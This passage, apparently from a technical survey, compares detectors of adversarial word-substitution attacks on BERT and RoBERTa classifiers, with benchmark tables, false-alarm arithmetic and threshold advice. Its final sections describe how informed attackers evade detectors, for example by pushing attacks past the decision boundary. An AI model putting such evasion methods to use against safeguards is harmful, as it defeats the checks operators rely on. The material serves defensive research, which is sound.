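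FGWS has therefore detected most of the attacks it can detect by the time its FPR reaches 10%, and accepting more false alarms would add few detections beyond chance. RDE continues to detect more attacks as the threshold loosens. An operator who can tolerate few false alarms would do better with FGWS here, although the two look equal on AUC alone.

FGWS has an AUC of 70.9% against BAE on IMDB, but it would have at least 73% if it ranked the texts below its threshold at random. The attacks it misses therefore look slightly less suspicious than ordinary clean texts. This may be because the classifier's confidence in a clean review often starts near 100%, so replacing words can only lower it. Confidence in an altered review starts lower, and replacements that fail to undo the attack can raise it.

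### Misspellings

Yoo and colleagues also tested an attack that misspells words, using 3,000 attacked texts. They did not include FGWS, which often cannot find a synonym for a misspelled word. The table gives AUC in percent.

| Detector | IMDB, BERT | IMDB, RoBERTa | AG News, BERT | AG News, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 55.0 | 64.0 | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| MLE | 90.2 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 77.5 |
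| RDE | 91.0 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 91.0 |

On IMDB, perplexity does little better than guessing at detecting misspelling attacks, even though a misspelling usually raises perplexity a great deal. This is probably because a few misspelled words have little effect on the average over a long review. The feature-based methods do much better, since they don't depend on how the attacker altered the text. RDE's AUC on IMDB is still lower for misspellings than for any of the four word-substitution attacks, though.

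### Detectors that change the text and watch the label

Like FGWS, several newer detectors alter the incoming text and check how the victim classifier responds. They differ in which words they alter and how.

WDR, from 2022, deletes each word in turn and records how the victim classifier's scores change. A second classifier, trained on clean and adversarial texts, uses these score changes to decide whether the text is adversarial. A 44-word text needs 45 runs of the victim classifier, one for the original text and one for each deletion.

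GradMask, also from 2022, masks the words with the largest gradients and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes enough. It runs the classifier only twice, but the defender needs access to the gradients.

Zhang and colleagues add a repair step. Their first detector, MLMD, masks one word at a time and lets RoBERTa propose three words for each gap. The victim classifier then labels all the reconstructed texts. For a text of n words, the score is

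S = (number of reconstructed texts with a different label from the input) / 3n.

A 20-word text gives 60 reconstructed versions. If 15 of them change the label, S is 0.25. A clean text should usually keep its label whichever word RoBERTa rewrites, while an altered text should often switch back to its original label.

A second version, GradMLMD, reduces the number of runs by masking only the 30% of words with the largest gradients. The 20-word text needs 18 reconstructed versions instead of 60. In 43 of 48 tests, GradMLMD's F1 was at most half a point below MLMD's, and sometimes higher.

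The repair step, which fills the masked gaps, helps GradMLMD but not RTD-Guard. When Zhang and colleagues left the gaps masked, GradMLMD's F1 against PWWS on AG News fell from 96.2% to 90.5%. This may be because the words selected using gradients often carry a clean text's meaning, which a mask removes but a plausible filler can preserve. The words selected using ELECTRA usually matter less to the label, so masking them does less damage.

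### UAPAD: one push for every text

Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, leave the words alone and alter the numbers that represent them. Their detector, UAPAD, uses a universal adversarial perturbation, a single vector δ that changes the classifier's label for most texts when added to their word vectors. The defender builds and uses it as follows:

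1. Take texts from an unrelated dataset and adjust their word vectors until the classifier is more than 85% confident of its label for each.
2. Search for a vector δ, of fixed length, that increases the classifier's total error on all these inputs.
3. For a new text x, run the classifier on x and on x + 0.5δ. Flag the text if the two labels differ.

The method relies on a small push changing the label of a text near the decision boundary but not that of an ordinary text. The invented classifier from earlier sections labels a review "positive" when its first feature exceeds its second. Suppose the push adds 0.5 to the first feature and subtracts 0.5 from the second. The altered review at (2.4, 2.5) moves to (2.9, 2.0) and its label changes from negative to positive, so the detector flags it. An ordinary negative review at (1, 4) moves to (1.5, 3.5) and stays negative.

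But this push would miss an attack in the other direction. An altered negative review at (2.6, 2.5), which the classifier now labels positive, would only move further into the positive class. With two classes, a vector that pushes every text towards the same label should miss all attacks that end with that label. The published accuracy and F1 on SST-2 imply that UAPAD caught about 80% of TextFooler attacks at a 13% FPR. Either most of those attacks ended in one class, or the real vector affects different texts in different ways, but Gao and colleagues do not explain which.

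### How far the newer detectors pass RDE

Zhu and colleagues tested RTD-Guard, WDR and GradMask on the Yoo benchmark with BERT. The table gives the TPR at a 10% FPR, averaged over the four attacks. The fifth row uses the RDE results that Yoo and colleagues had published.

| Detector | AG News | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 48% | 31% | 27% |
| MLE | 73% | 84% | 36% |
| FGWS | 76% | 77% | 79% |
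| RDE, from Zhu and colleagues | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| RDE, from Yoo and colleagues | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| WDR | 94% | 96% | 97% |
| GradMask | 94% | 94% | 98% |
| RTD-Guard | 98% | 98% | 99% |

RTD-Guard has the best or joint best TPR, F1 and AUC in 11 of the 12 combinations. The exception is TextFooler-adjusted on IMDB, where RDE has an AUC of 98.0% and RTD-Guard 96.5%.

The size of RTD-Guard's lead depends on which RDE results one uses. On Yelp under PWWS, Zhu and colleagues give RDE a TPR of 83.8%, almost 14 points below RTD-Guard. Yoo and colleagues originally reported 92.7%, which reduces the gap to 5 points. With the original RDE results, WDR and GradMask are within about two points of RDE on every dataset, so the evidence that they improve on it is weak. RTD-Guard still leads by two to four points.

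Zhu and colleagues do not state whether they reran the older detectors or copied their scores, and there is evidence for both. For FGWS on IMDB, 10 of their 12 values match those of Yoo and colleagues exactly and the other two differ by at most 0.2 points, which would be unlikely if they had drawn new test samples. But their perplexity results differ by up to 5 points on IMDB and by almost 10 on AG News. They also list BERT's accuracy on IMDB as 99.0%, compared with 91.9% in the original benchmark, so the clean texts may differ too.

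The comparison leaves out SST-2, the dataset on which the older methods do worst, so RTD-Guard's lead may not extend to short texts.

### Tests that reran the baselines

Zhang and colleagues reran the competing methods. They adjusted the original programs for FGWS, WDR and GradMask and looked for the best settings. Each test used 500 clean and 500 adversarial texts. The table gives F1 scores for BERT, in percent. The DeepWordBug attack misspells words.

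| Dataset and attack | FGWS | WDR | GradMask | MLMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, PWWS | 88.5 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 96.1 |
| AG News, TextFooler | 86.8 | 97.1 | 96.9 | 98.5 |
| AG News, DeepWordBug | not tested | 90.3 | 90.3 | 94.0 |
| IMDB, PWWS | 88.1 | 95.0 | 94.3 | 94.5 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | 86.7 | 94.9 | 92.5 | 94.7 |
| IMDB, DeepWordBug | not tested | 90.9 | 87.5 | 93.6 |
| SST-2, PWWS | 79.0 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 84.8 |
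| SST-2, TextFooler | 71.1 | 80.7 | 81.6 | 87.9 |
| SST-2, DeepWordBug | not tested | 73.7 | 77.6 | 83.9 |

MLMD's advantage is largest on short texts and misspellings. On IMDB, WDR is slightly better against both word-substitution attacks. Zhang and colleagues did not include RDE, so their results do not show whether MLMD improves on it.

The F1 scores also hide large differences in false alarms. Since the test sets are balanced, accuracy and F1 together determine the TPR and FPR. For PWWS on SST-2 they imply roughly these rates:

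| Detector | Accuracy | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGWS | 82.1% | 67% | 3% |
| WDR | 78.7% | 85% | 28% |
| GradMask | 76.5% | 89% | 36% |
| MLMD | 83.7% | 91% | 24% |

FGWS has the lowest F1 of the four but a far lower false positive rate (FPR). It was also strong against PWWS on short texts in the Yoo benchmark. Few operators could accept a detector that flags a quarter of genuine texts. Comparing the methods at a 10% FPR would require changing the other three detectors' thresholds, and these figures don't show how many attacks they would then miss.

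Gao and colleagues generated their own attacks as well and tested all the detectors on balanced sets of 3,000 texts. These are the accuracies for TextFooler attacks on BERT:

| Detector | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 79.6% | 83.7% | 79.9% |
| DISP | 71.2% | 68.8% | 86.7% |
| FGWS | 70.2% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| RDE | 78.0% | 83.2% | 85.0% |
| UAPAD | 83.7% | 84.1% | 95.8% |

UAPAD leads by 9 points on AG News but by less than half a point on IMDB. RDE does little better than MLE overall and slightly worse on two of the three datasets, unlike in the Yoo benchmark.

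Some of these figures may be unreliable. On a balanced set, a detector with accuracy A must have an F1 of at least 2 − 1/A. UAPAD's accuracy on IMDB is 84.1%, so its F1 should be at least 81.1%, but the published value is 72.6%. RDE's F1 on IMDB is also too low for its accuracy on a balanced set. Either the sets were not balanced as described or some of the numbers are wrong. MLE and FGWS also have identical scores against one of the attacks on SST-2, which may be a copying error.

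In *CASN*, Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2023) also compared detectors on the four standard attacks. Their own detector uses a network trained to remove noise from BERT's representation of a text, and measures how far the representation moves as a result. It should move further for adversarial texts. CASN's AUC with BERT was between 89.1% and 99.9%, and was above RDE's in every test. Scores close to 100% are surprising because the adversarial sets include attacks that failed to change the label, and Yoo and colleagues noted that failed attempts can be nearly identical to clean texts.

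The CASN tests only partly reproduce FGWS's weakness against BAE. FGWS had a lower AUC under BAE than under PWWS on SST-2 (69.5% vs. 79.2%) and AG News (75.9% vs. 84.3%). But on IMDB its AUC was between 87.1% and 87.7% for all four attacks, without the 20-point drop that Yoo and colleagues found.

DISP's ranking relative to FGWS also varies between comparisons. It usually did worse than FGWS in earlier comparisons, but in the CASN tests on AG News under TextFooler, its accuracy was 89.1% and that of FGWS was 75.5%. Gao and colleagues found a similar gap.

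### What each method requires

In the table, n is the number of words in the text. The last column includes the run that gives the original label. With any method, the operator also needs some clean texts to set the threshold for a chosen false positive rate.

| Method | Task data to build it | Adversarial examples | Access to the classifier | Extra language model | Classifier runs per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
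| Perplexity | none | none | none | GPT-2 | 1 |
| FGWS | word counts from the training set | for tuning | confidence scores | none | 2 |
| MLE | labelled training texts | none | feature vectors | none | 1 |
| RDE | labelled training texts | none | feature vectors | none | 1 |
| DISP | clean texts | artificial alterations for training | none | two BERT models | 1 |
| ADFAR | labelled training texts | for training | retraining | none | 1 |
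| WDR | clean texts | for training | class scores | none | n + 1 |
| GradMask | none | none for training | gradients | none | 2 |
| GradMLMD | clean texts | for the threshold | gradients | RoBERTa | about 0.9n + 1 |
| UAPAD | none, only unrelated texts | none for training | gradients and word vectors | none | 2 |
| RTD-Guard | none | none for training | confidence scores | ELECTRA | 2 |

The sources disagree about whether FGWS needs adversarial examples because they count different uses. Yoo and colleagues list them as necessary for validation but not for training. Gao and colleagues combine training and validation in one column, so they mark FGWS as needing adversarial data. Zhu and colleagues count only training data and call FGWS "data-free".

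All three descriptions fit, because FGWS trains nothing but uses attacks to tune its frequency threshold.

The same distinction applies to some newer methods. Gao and colleagues list UAPAD as needing no clean or adversarial data, but they report in their appendix that they used both to select hyperparameters. They kept the perturbation strength at 0.5 in all their tests. Zhu and colleagues chose RTD-Guard's threshold on a validation set but don't say whether it contained attacks.

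A customer who sees only labels and confidence scores can use perplexity, DISP or RTD-Guard. FGWS also needs the training set's word counts or a substitute for them. WDR needs only the outputs, but one run per word is expensive. Zhu and colleagues measured the total time for 2,444 AG News texts, which the classifier alone processes in 8.9 seconds:

| Detector | Total time |
|---|---|
| RTD-Guard | 35 s |
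| MLE | 41 s |
| RDE | 64 s |
| FGWS | 78 s |
| Perplexity | 123 s |
| GradMask | 168 s |
| WDR | 384 s |

Gao and colleagues found a very different order. On 1,500 SST-2 sentences, UAPAD took 3.6 seconds, FGWS 4.2, DISP 19.2 and RDE 76.8. They call these figures training time in one place and detection time in another. If RDE's figure includes fitting, which the operator does only once, it overstates the time RDE needs for each new text.

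### Would a confidence threshold do as well?

Many of these detectors depend on altered texts lying near the decision boundary, where the classifier is unsure. An operator could test for this directly by flagging every text that the classifier labels with confidence below some threshold, which needs no extra model or run. Yoo, Zhang, Gao, Zhu and their colleagues all omit this baseline, so their results don't show how much the more elaborate methods improve on it.

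Some evidence suggests that a simple confidence threshold could be a strong competitor. Zhu and colleagues print three altered news items with confidences of 0.54, 0.63 and 0.72, while the originals had at least 0.97. A threshold of 0.9 would separate the altered items from the originals, though three chosen examples are weak evidence.

In Colombo and colleagues' broader tests with BERT, their Mahalanobis detector had a slightly higher AUC when it used the classifier's final class scores than when it used the full feature vector. In a two-class task, confidence depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a detector that uses both scores has little more information than a confidence threshold, adding only their overall level.

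Other results suggest that feature-based methods measure more than the classifier's confidence. When Yoo and colleagues made attacks continue until the classifier was over 90% confident in the wrong label, RDE lost only a few points of AUC. A detector that flags inputs below 90% confidence would have missed all of these attacks, and an attacker who can read the confidence scores can tell when to stop.

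The threshold's performance would depend on how confident the classifier is on clean texts. If its confidence is above 95% on 90% of them, a threshold of 95% gives a 10% FPR and catches every attack that leaves the confidence below 95%. If the classifier is often unsure, the threshold has to be much lower to keep the same FPR. Zhang and colleagues observed that older designs such as CNNs and LSTMs usually give their labels only moderate confidence, which would leave a smaller difference in confidence between clean and altered texts. Short texts would probably cause the same problem.

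Some false alarms would still be useful. BERT mislabels about 8% of clean IMDB reviews in the Yoo benchmark, and if its confidence is low on many of them, a person checking the flagged texts would also find classification errors that no attack caused.

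## How detection changes when attacks are rare, failed or mixed with unusual text

Most of the results so far come from test sets where about half the texts are adversarial, every attack succeeded, and the clean texts come from the same source as the classifier's training data. Texts that reach a working system will probably differ in all three respects.

### Two ways to build a test set

In one of two designs that Yoo and colleagues describe for testing detectors, researchers draw two sets of texts that don't overlap. They attack the texts in one set that the classifier labels correctly and keep the successful attacks. The other set supplies the clean texts. Researchers can include any number of each, but they usually choose equal numbers.

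With a single sample, researchers attack the correctly labelled texts in it and use the whole original sample as the clean texts. Every adversarial text then appears alongside its own original, and the researchers no longer control the balance:

adversarial texts per clean text = classifier's accuracy × attack success rate.

For TextFooler on IMDB with BERT, the ratio of adversarial to clean texts is 0.919 × 0.99, or 0.91, so the test set is nearly balanced. For TextFooler-adjusted on AG News, the ratio is 0.942 × 0.05, or about one adversarial text for every 21 clean ones.

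The table compares the designs for TextFooler-adjusted attacks on BERT, using IMDB reviews. Each cell gives the percentage for separate samples on the left and for a single sample on the right.

| Detector | AUC | TPR at 10% FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 67.9 / 66.7 | 24.5 / 24.3 | 36.5 / 25.0 |
| FGWS | 78.4 / 76.6 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 80.6 / 60.1 |
| MLE | 95.3 / 95.0 | 88.3 / 87.0 | 89.1 / 67.6 |
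| RDE | 98.7 / 98.6 | 98.8 / 98.8 | 95.0 / 73.7 |

RDE's AUC and TPR hardly change, but its F1 falls by 21 points because there are more clean texts to flag by mistake. With 100 adversarial and 100 clean texts, RDE catches 99 attacks and wrongly flags 10 clean texts, so 91% of its flags are correct. With 700 clean texts it wrongly flags 70, and only 59% are correct. (Yoo and colleagues put the ratio at around one adversarial text to nine clean ones, but their TPR and F1 scores fit a ratio of about one to seven.)

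F1 can therefore make an easily detected attack look hard to detect. In the single-sample tests on IMDB, RDE catches a slightly larger share of TextFooler-adjusted attacks than of TextFooler attacks, but its F1 is much lower against TextFooler-adjusted (73.7% compared with 93.2%). On AG News, its F1 against TextFooler-adjusted is only 47.4%, even though its AUC is 96.6%.

### When one text in a hundred is adversarial

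Suppose a service receives 10,000 texts a day and 1% of them are adversarial. Its detector has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10%, which would be a good result in most of the published tests. It catches 95 of the 100 attacks and wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 clean texts. Fewer than 9% of the 1,085 texts it flags are adversarial.

In general, if a share π of the texts is adversarial,

precision = π × TPR / (π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR).

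The table applies this to the same detector. The last column gives the FPR at which half the flags would be correct if the TPR stayed at 95%.

| Share adversarial | Flags per 10,000 texts | Precision at 10% FPR | FPR for 50% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,850 | 51% | 10.6% |
| 1% | 1,085 | 8.8% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 1,009 | 0.9% | 0.095% |

In practice the TPR would fall too, because a lower FPR requires a stricter threshold. Mozes and colleagues are among the few who tested stricter thresholds. In their hardest test on IMDB, FGWS caught 34% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. If 1% of texts were adversarial, about a quarter of its flags would be correct, and it would miss two-thirds of the attacks. Colombo and colleagues instead set their thresholds to catch 90% of attacks, and LAROUSSE then wrongly flagged an average of 32% of clean texts with BERT. If 1% of texts were again adversarial,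 fewer than 3% of its flags would be correct.

Accuracy is even less informative than F1 when attacks are rare. If 1% of inputs are attacks, a detector that never flags anything is 99% accurate. In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) expected most real inputs to be benign, so they chose the threshold for detecting adversarial images to limit false alarms instead of maximising accuracy.

A precision of 9% can still be useful if the next step takes little work. The detector has flagged 1,085 of 10,000 texts and left only five attacks among the other 8,915. A slower classifier could recheck the flagged texts, but few operators could reject them all or ask a person to read that many every day.

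The meaning of "false positive rate" can differ between studies. *Repairing Adversarial Texts through Perturbation* (2022) uses it for the share of flagged texts that are actually normal, which is 1 minus precision, and reports averages of 26% and 21% for two classifiers. The term usually means the share of normal texts that are flagged. On a balanced test set, a detector that catches 90% of attacks and has 26% normal texts among its flags would have a false positive rate of about 32% by the usual definition.

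### Attacks that fail

The benchmark of Yoo and colleagues discards attacks that don't change the label. How much this leaves out depends on the attack. These are the success rates against BERT:

| Attack | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 99% | 81% | 96% |
| PWWS | 97% | 57% | 87% |
| BAE | 64% | 14% | 61% |
| TextFooler-adjusted | 11% | 5% | 5% |

Yoo and colleagues also tried counting failed attempts as adversarial. The AUC of both RDE and MLE fell drastically for BAE and TextFooler-adjusted but changed little for TextFooler and PWWS. They attribute the small change to how few TextFooler and PWWS attempts fail. RDE still did considerably better than MLE in most cases.

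A drop of this kind follows from the way AUC works. If a share s of the attempts succeeds, then

AUC for all attempts = s × AUC for successes + (1 − s) × AUC for failures.

If failed attempts looked just like clean texts, the AUC for them would be 50%. Including them in the test would then lower RDE's AUC on IMDB from 98.7% to about 55% against TextFooler-adjusted, but by only half a point against TextFooler. Real failed attempts probably differ somewhat from clean texts, so the true drop should be smaller. But a low score in such a test mostly reflects how often the attack fails, and Yoo and colleagues warn against taking it as a sign of a clever attack.

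Xu and colleagues measured detection of failed attacks separately. Their image detector simplifies each picture, for example by reducing the number of colours or smoothing it, and flags the picture if the classifier's output changes too much. It caught between 84.5% and 98.2% of successful attacks on three datasets, but only 20% to 25% of failed ones. This is expected, because a failed attack leaves the label correct, and simplifying the picture usually does too. FGWS and RTD-Guard should have the same weakness, since they also look for a change in the classifier's output. A discriminator such as DISP examines the words themselves, so it could still detect a failed attack.

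Whether failed attacks should count depends on what the detector is for. If it is meant to prevent wrong labels, the operator gains nothing from catching an attack that failed. If it is meant to keep attack text out of reviews used to measure public opinion, the text is unwanted whatever its label. If it is meant to find attackers, failed attacks are valuable evidence. TextFooler sends an average of 558 queries to the classifier for each IMDB review it attacks, so an attacker who runs it against the live service submits hundreds of slightly different versions of one review, most of which don't change the label.

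Xu and colleagues treat an alarm on a failed attack as a useful early warning and an alarm on a legitimate input as always undesirable. They therefore report separate alarm rates for successful attacks, failed attacks and legitimate inputs. This is more informative than a single score because readers can decide which alarms they would want.

### Honest text on a new topic

Feature-distance detectors can mistake a harmless text on a new subject for an attack. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Separating Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Samples in Text Classification*, compared the two kinds of text, taking the adversarial examples from Yoo and colleagues' benchmark. They computed the equivalent of Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis score at each of the 12 layers of BERT and RoBERTa.

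Unusual text and adversarial text stand out at different layers of a model. News items, short film-review sentences and restaurant reviews were all easy to tell from ordinary IMDB reviews in the early layers of a BERT classifier trained on IMDB. Adversarial texts looked normal in those layers and became distinguishable only from about the tenth layer. By the last layer, the restaurant reviews and film-review sentences had moved closer to the IMDB reviews, but the news items were still far away.

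MLE and RDE use the last layer, so a film-review detector would probably raise many false alarms on news and fewer on restaurant reviews. Chiang and Lee measured how well the scores separate the groups. They didn't measure the FPR at a threshold set on IMDB or test RDE, so the size of the effect on RDE is a prediction.

The proposed detector has two checks. The first uses the second layer to identify text from another source, which the operator declines to label. The second flags any remaining text as adversarial if the classifier's confidence is low. Each check's threshold is the 5th percentile of its scores on clean validation texts, so setting it requires no examples of attacks or unfamiliar text. Together the checks would stop about 9.75% of ordinary texts if their errors were independent.

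With BERT, the first check had an AUC of at least 96% for the IMDB and SST-2 classifiers and between 86% and 93% for the AG News classifier. In a test with 500 ordinary, 500 adversarial and 500 unfamiliar texts, the full system sorted 91% correctly when the classifier was trained on IMDB, the attack was TextFooler and the unfamiliar texts were news. It sorted only 53% correctly when the classifier was trained on AG News, the attack was BAE and the unfamiliar texts were restaurant reviews, compared with 33% for guessing.

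The second check also includes the confidence baseline that the larger comparisons omit. The table gives AUCs for BERT in percent, with the baseline on the left of each pair and RDE, the method from Yoo and colleagues, on the right.

| Attack | IMDB | AG News | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 98 / 97.7 | 97 / 96.9 | 90 / 87.7 |
| PWWS | 98 / 95.2 | 94 / 95.4 | 88 / 86.6 |
| BAE | 97 / 96.9 | 89 / 96.9 | 75 / 81.0 |
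| TextFooler-adjusted | 82 / 98.7 | 88 / 97.5 | 85 / not tested |

Confidence alone matches or beats RDE against TextFooler on all three datasets and against PWWS on two. RDE is clearly better against BAE on AG News and SST-2, and against TextFooler-adjusted. However, the two studies chose their clean texts differently. Chiang and Lee used the originals of other texts that the same attack had altered successfully, and added originals from failed attacks only when they had too few. The classifier had labelled all these originals correctly. Using only such texts favours the confidence check because it excludes many clean texts the classifier is unsure about.

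The same choice probably makes a confidence threshold look worse against TextFooler-adjusted on IMDB. If that attack succeeds mainly on borderline reviews, the clean set consists of borderline reviews too, and the AUC of 82% may understate how well the threshold would do on ordinary ones.

A classifier's confidence is not a reliable way to recognize non-adversarial text from unfamiliar sources. Chiang and Lee found that classifiers had high confidence on some unfamiliar datasets and low confidence on others. A detector that used only confidence would flag many texts from some new sources and almost none from others, which is why Chiang and Lee put the second-layer check first.

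### Rare words, unusual grammar and typing errors

Names and jargon are the likely problem for FGWS, and Chiang and Lee's results indirectly support this. They compared each text's vocabulary with the average of the training texts, giving more weight to distinctive words. Adversarial texts were about as similar to the average as clean ones, because the attacks had replaced less than a quarter of the words. Clean texts from another dataset were usually much less similar. FGWS would therefore probably find more words to replace in a clean text from a new field than in an attacked text from a familiar one. The comparison doesn't show whether those replacements would also lower the classifier's confidence.

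Perplexity filters should raise false alarms on dialect, because a language model trained mostly on standard English will find its grammar and spelling improbable. For people writing in a second language, the best-known evidence of bias suggests the opposite, that a model finds their text more predictable. Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, ran seven detectors of AI-generated text on essays from the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which adapts the study, gives an average false positive rate of 61% for 91 essays.

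The essays that all seven detectors flagged had lower perplexity than the others. Detectors of AI-generated text often treat low perplexity as suspicious, whereas a filter for adversarial text flags high perplexity. Second-language writers who use simple, common words may therefore trigger the adversarial filter less often than others, but those who make many errors may trigger it more often, since a single misspelling can raise the perplexity of a short text severalfold. The net effect is hard to predict from these results.

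Typing errors are the obvious risk for DISP, because an accidental misspelling looks the same as a deliberate one. Under the any-word rule, DISP will often flag a review with one accidental misspelling. Checking the classifier's confidence as well should remove many of these false alarms.

These predictions about names, dialect and typing errors follow from how the methods work. An operator should test them on local data before relying on them.

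### Setting the threshold and rechecking it

An FPR based on the number of false alarms the operator can handle is a better starting point than the conventional 10%. Suppose the service with 10,000 texts a day has staff to read 200 of them. If 95 of those are real attacks, the staff can handle 105 false alarms among the 9,900 clean texts, an FPR of about 1.1%. The operator can then choose the detector with the highest TPR at that rate.

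The operator should set the threshold using recent clean texts that the detector was not fitted on, and a low FPR requires many of them. If the operator sets the threshold for a 1% FPR with 1,000 clean texts, only ten lie beyond it, and the true rate could easily be from 0.5% to 1.7%. With 10,000 texts, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

A threshold's false positive rate needs to be checked on a second clean sample. Xu and colleagues set thresholds that at most 5% of legitimate images exceeded, then measured the false positive rate on held-out images. It was 4.0% and 4.9% on two datasets but 8.3% on the third, even though both halves of each dataset came from the same source.

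Unlabelled live traffic can serve as the clean sample only if attacks are much rarer than the target FPR. If 1% of the traffic is adversarial and the threshold flags the most suspicious 10%, the FPR is still about 9%. But if the threshold flags only the top 1%, most of the flagged texts may be attacks. The threshold is then too strict, and the detector will miss attacks that the operator had the capacity to review.

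Some recent studies test whether a threshold still works when the source of the data changes. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), which concerns adversarial images, sets its threshold for a 2% FPR on clean validation images and includes tests on a different dataset and with a different attack. In detection of AI-generated text, *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) trained a detector on nine of ten subject areas and tested it on the one left out. Performance fell well short of the original level whichever area was left out, and training on more datasets did not fully solve the problem. According to the study, TPR at a 1% FPR is more revealing than AUC in these tests.

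Invisible changes to text can make a detector's threshold unreliable. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-generated text on altered human-written documents, with each detector's threshold set for a 1% FPR. With misspellings, every detector's FPR was 1% or below. Zero-width characters, which readers can't see, raised one detector's FPR to 98% but barely affected several others. Attackers could exploit this, but a new text editor or a change in how a website stores its text might also introduce unusual characters.

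After launch, the share of texts flagged is the easiest warning sign to monitor. In the example with a 10% FPR, the detector flags about 10.9% of texts. A rise to 15% could simply mean that attacks have gone from 1% to about 6% of the traffic, or that the FPR has gone from 10% to about 14%. Reading 100 randomly chosen flagged texts can show which is more likely, because about 37 would be adversarial in the first case and only about 6 in the second. Reviewers have to look for signs of substitution as well as a wrong label, because the classifier also mislabels some unaltered texts.

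An overall FPR can hide a problem with one group of texts. Suppose 90% of the clean texts are film reviews with an FPR of 10%, and the rest are restaurant reviews with an FPR of 40%. The overall FPR is 13%, which looks like a small drift despite the much higher rate for restaurant reviews. The operator should therefore check the FPR separately by topic, length, predicted label and, where possible, language background. A separate threshold for restaurant reviews would restore their FPR to 10%, but the detector would miss more attacks among them. If it would miss too many, the operator can refit the detector with restaurant reviews included, and must then set the threshold again on new clean texts.

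## Attackers who take the detector into account

The standard attack programs stop as soon as the victim classifier's label changes, whether or not a detector would flag the result. An attacker who knows about the detector can choose whichever of these programs the detector catches least often, or search for texts that fool both the classifier and the detector. A detection rate measured on attacks that ignore the detector is therefore an upper estimate of the rate against an informed attacker.

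The choice between existing attacks also affects how often an attacker evades detection. PWWS fools BERT on IMDB more often than BAE does, but the FGWS detector catches a larger share of PWWS's successful attacks. As a result, only 11% of PWWS attempts get past both the classifier and the detector, compared with 24% of BAE attempts.

### Ten image detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors of adversarial images from seven papers. They considered three levels of knowledge:

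- An unaware attacker does not know that there is a detector.
- A partly informed attacker knows the type of detector and how its owner trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor its exact training data.
- A fully informed attacker also knows all the detector's parameters.

Six of the ten detectors did much worse than their inventors had reported, even when the attacker used a strong standard attack and didn't know about the detector. All ten failed against a fully informed attacker. Five gave no extra protection, three slightly increased the change the attacker had to make to the image, and two were effective only on simple datasets.

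One of the ten detectors retrains the classifier with an extra class for adversarial images. On handwritten digits, it caught 98.5% of attacks that weren't designed to evade it. Attacks that took the extra class into account succeeded every time, and they changed the image only 10% more on average.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that the properties these detectors relied on were not inherent in adversarial images. Closeness to the decision boundary is not inherent in adversarial text either, since an attack can continue past the boundary.

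### What the image tests of Mahalanobis distance covered

Lee and colleagues published their Mahalanobis detector a year later, but all four of their attacks target only the classifier. They cite Carlini and Wagner's 2017 paper as the source of the CW attack but use the attack only in its ordinary form. The detector's AUC of 95.8% against CW on CIFAR-10 therefore applies to an attacker who is unaware of the detector.

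The paper's test of transfer from FGSM to other attacks measures how well the detector works on attacks it was not fitted on. The attacker in that test still ignores the detector, so the test doesn't fill this gap. The paper also describes the method as robust, but this refers to small training sets and wrong training labels.

These results are weak evidence about informed attacks on text. An attacker can slightly adjust any of the 3,072 colour values in a small CIFAR-10 image, while TextFooler has at most 50 candidates for each word, so steering a text's feature vector precisely should be harder. On the other hand, the text version of the detector omits the extra layers and pre-processing used for images, which could make it easier to evade.

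### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Yoo and colleagues tested an attacker who can't see the model's parameters but knows that the detector examines the feature space. The attack continues until the classifier is more than 90% confident in the wrong label. The table gives AUC on IMDB in percent, with the ordinary attack on the left of each pair and the continued attack on the right.

| Attack and classifier | Perplexity | FGWS | MLE | RDE |
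|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, BERT | 76.9 / 79.0 | 87.1 / 87.9 | 94.5 / 93.0 | 97.7 / 94.7 |
| TextFooler, RoBERTa | 78.4 / 84.4 | 88.0 / 90.5 | 94.0 / 90.4 | 98.6 / 92.9 |
| PWWS, BERT | 71.7 / 73.7 | 90.8 / 92.2 | 92.4 / 90.7 | 95.2 / 92.4 |
| PWWS, RoBERTa | 76.1 / 81.7 | 93.6 / 95.3 | 93.3 / 90.1 | 97.2 / 92.0 |

(For TextFooler on RoBERTa, the paper prints RDE's loss as 5.0 points, but the two AUCs differ by 5.7.)

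RDE and MLE get worse because the continued attack moves the feature vector towards the centre of the wrong class. RDE's performance drops more than MLE's in every row, so its lead over MLE shrinks by roughly 40% to 50%. FGWS overtakes RDE under PWWS on RoBERTa.

Perplexity-based detection improves because the attacker has to change more words, and each awkward replacement makes the text less probable. FGWS also has more rare words to replace. It may also benefit from the classifier's higher confidence in the wrong label, since 95% confidence can fall much further than 55%.

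But this attack targeted the feature-based detectors, so the gains do not show that FGWS or perplexity would resist an attacker who targeted them. That attacker could choose common or fluent replacements, although Mozes and colleagues found that matching the original words' frequency weakened attacks.

### Detection rates fall more than AUC

Yoo and colleagues reported only AUC for the continued attacks. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, ran a similar test and also measured how many attacks each detector detected at a 10% false positive rate. They required at least 90% confidence in the wrong label on the three datasets below. The table gives the TPR in percent for TextFooler on BERT, again with the ordinary attack on the left. The "Confidence" method flags the texts on which the classifier is least confident.

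| Detector | SST-2 | AG News | Yelp |
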